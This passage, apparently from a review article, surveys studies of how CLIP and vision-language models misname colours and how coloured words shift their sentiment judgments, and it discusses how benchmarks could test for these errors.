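CLIP was mostly right when the object and background were both coloured, but it almost never gave the right answer for a white, grey or black object on a coloured background. When the caption was about the background, and the background was white, grey or black behind a coloured object, CLIP named the object's colour 93.2% of the time. It seems to treat "colour" as meaning something other than white, grey or black. A general preference for backgrounds would not explain both errors.

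CLIP lost only 1.5 points when Burgert and colleagues turned photographs of objects grey, so a network can recognise grey objects well and still be unable to identify them as grey.

Written words interfered with CLIP's colour naming even more. Arias and colleagues gave it the Stroop test, in which the name of one colour is written in another, such as "green" in red letters. On a white background, CLIP chose the colour of the letters 16.7% of the time and the colour named by the word 81.1% of the time. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the colour of the letters 2.4% of the time, the named colour 59.5% and the background colour 38.0%.

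Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar network as their image encoder, so they could inherit some of these mistakes. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a related error in such models. An encoder usually divides an image into small squares, or patches, and passes a list of numbers for each patch to the language model. The researchers made 70 images in which an object or a few characters fitted exactly into one patch.

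The models named colours much less accurately when the characters and their background had different colours, and their wrong answers tended to match the background colour. In one case, a model correctly described a digit 9 as green, but its answer did not depend on the digit's colour. It still answered "green" after the researchers made the digit blue, but changed its answer when they recoloured the area around the digit.

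Fan and colleagues used few images and very small objects, and a patch that contains both a thin character and its background is bound to mix their colours. The result is therefore a reason for caution about small details, but it does not show how often models misjudge the colour of a car or a strawberry. The models in the strawberry experiments did well on large objects, but the backgrounds were white, so there was no other colour to confuse with the object's.

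A benchmark can check for this error by giving the object and its surroundings different colours and recording which colour the model names. If most test images show green leaves among other green leaves, a model that uses the colour of the surroundings will score as well as one that uses the colour of the leaf.

### When the colour of a word changes its meaning

Vision-language models also read text in images, where colour is often only decoration. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether colour affects how models interpret the text. The researchers wrote 100 short sentences that contained both praise and criticism, similar to "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". They turned these into images and asked four open models whether each text was positive, neutral or negative.

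They scored these answers as +1, 0 and −1. For each model, they compared the average score for all-black sentences with the average after colouring either the positive or the negative words. They tried six colours at three strengths for each set of words, which gives 36 coloured versions of each sentence. The table shows the largest shifts in each direction.

| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
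|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were most positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most negative when the negative words were red. A shift of 0.42 is large, equivalent to 42 of the 100 sentences moving from neutral to positive. Colour hardly changed the two LLaVA models' answers.

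These figures describe the worst of 36 versions, so the typical effect is smaller. The sentences also contain both praise and criticism, so a changed answer is not always wrong. But the words were the same in every version, so only their appearance can explain the change.

The effect also depended on the form of the text. In 100 longer texts, the praise came in one half and the criticism in the other. Qwen2-VL's answers always matched the second half, whatever the colour. IDEFICS2's answers usually matched the first half, but colour still affected them strongly, with a gap of 0.78 between its most positive and most negative average scores. If Ide and colleagues had tested only the longer texts, Qwen2-VL would have appeared unaffected by colour, although it was the most sensitive of the four models on short sentences.
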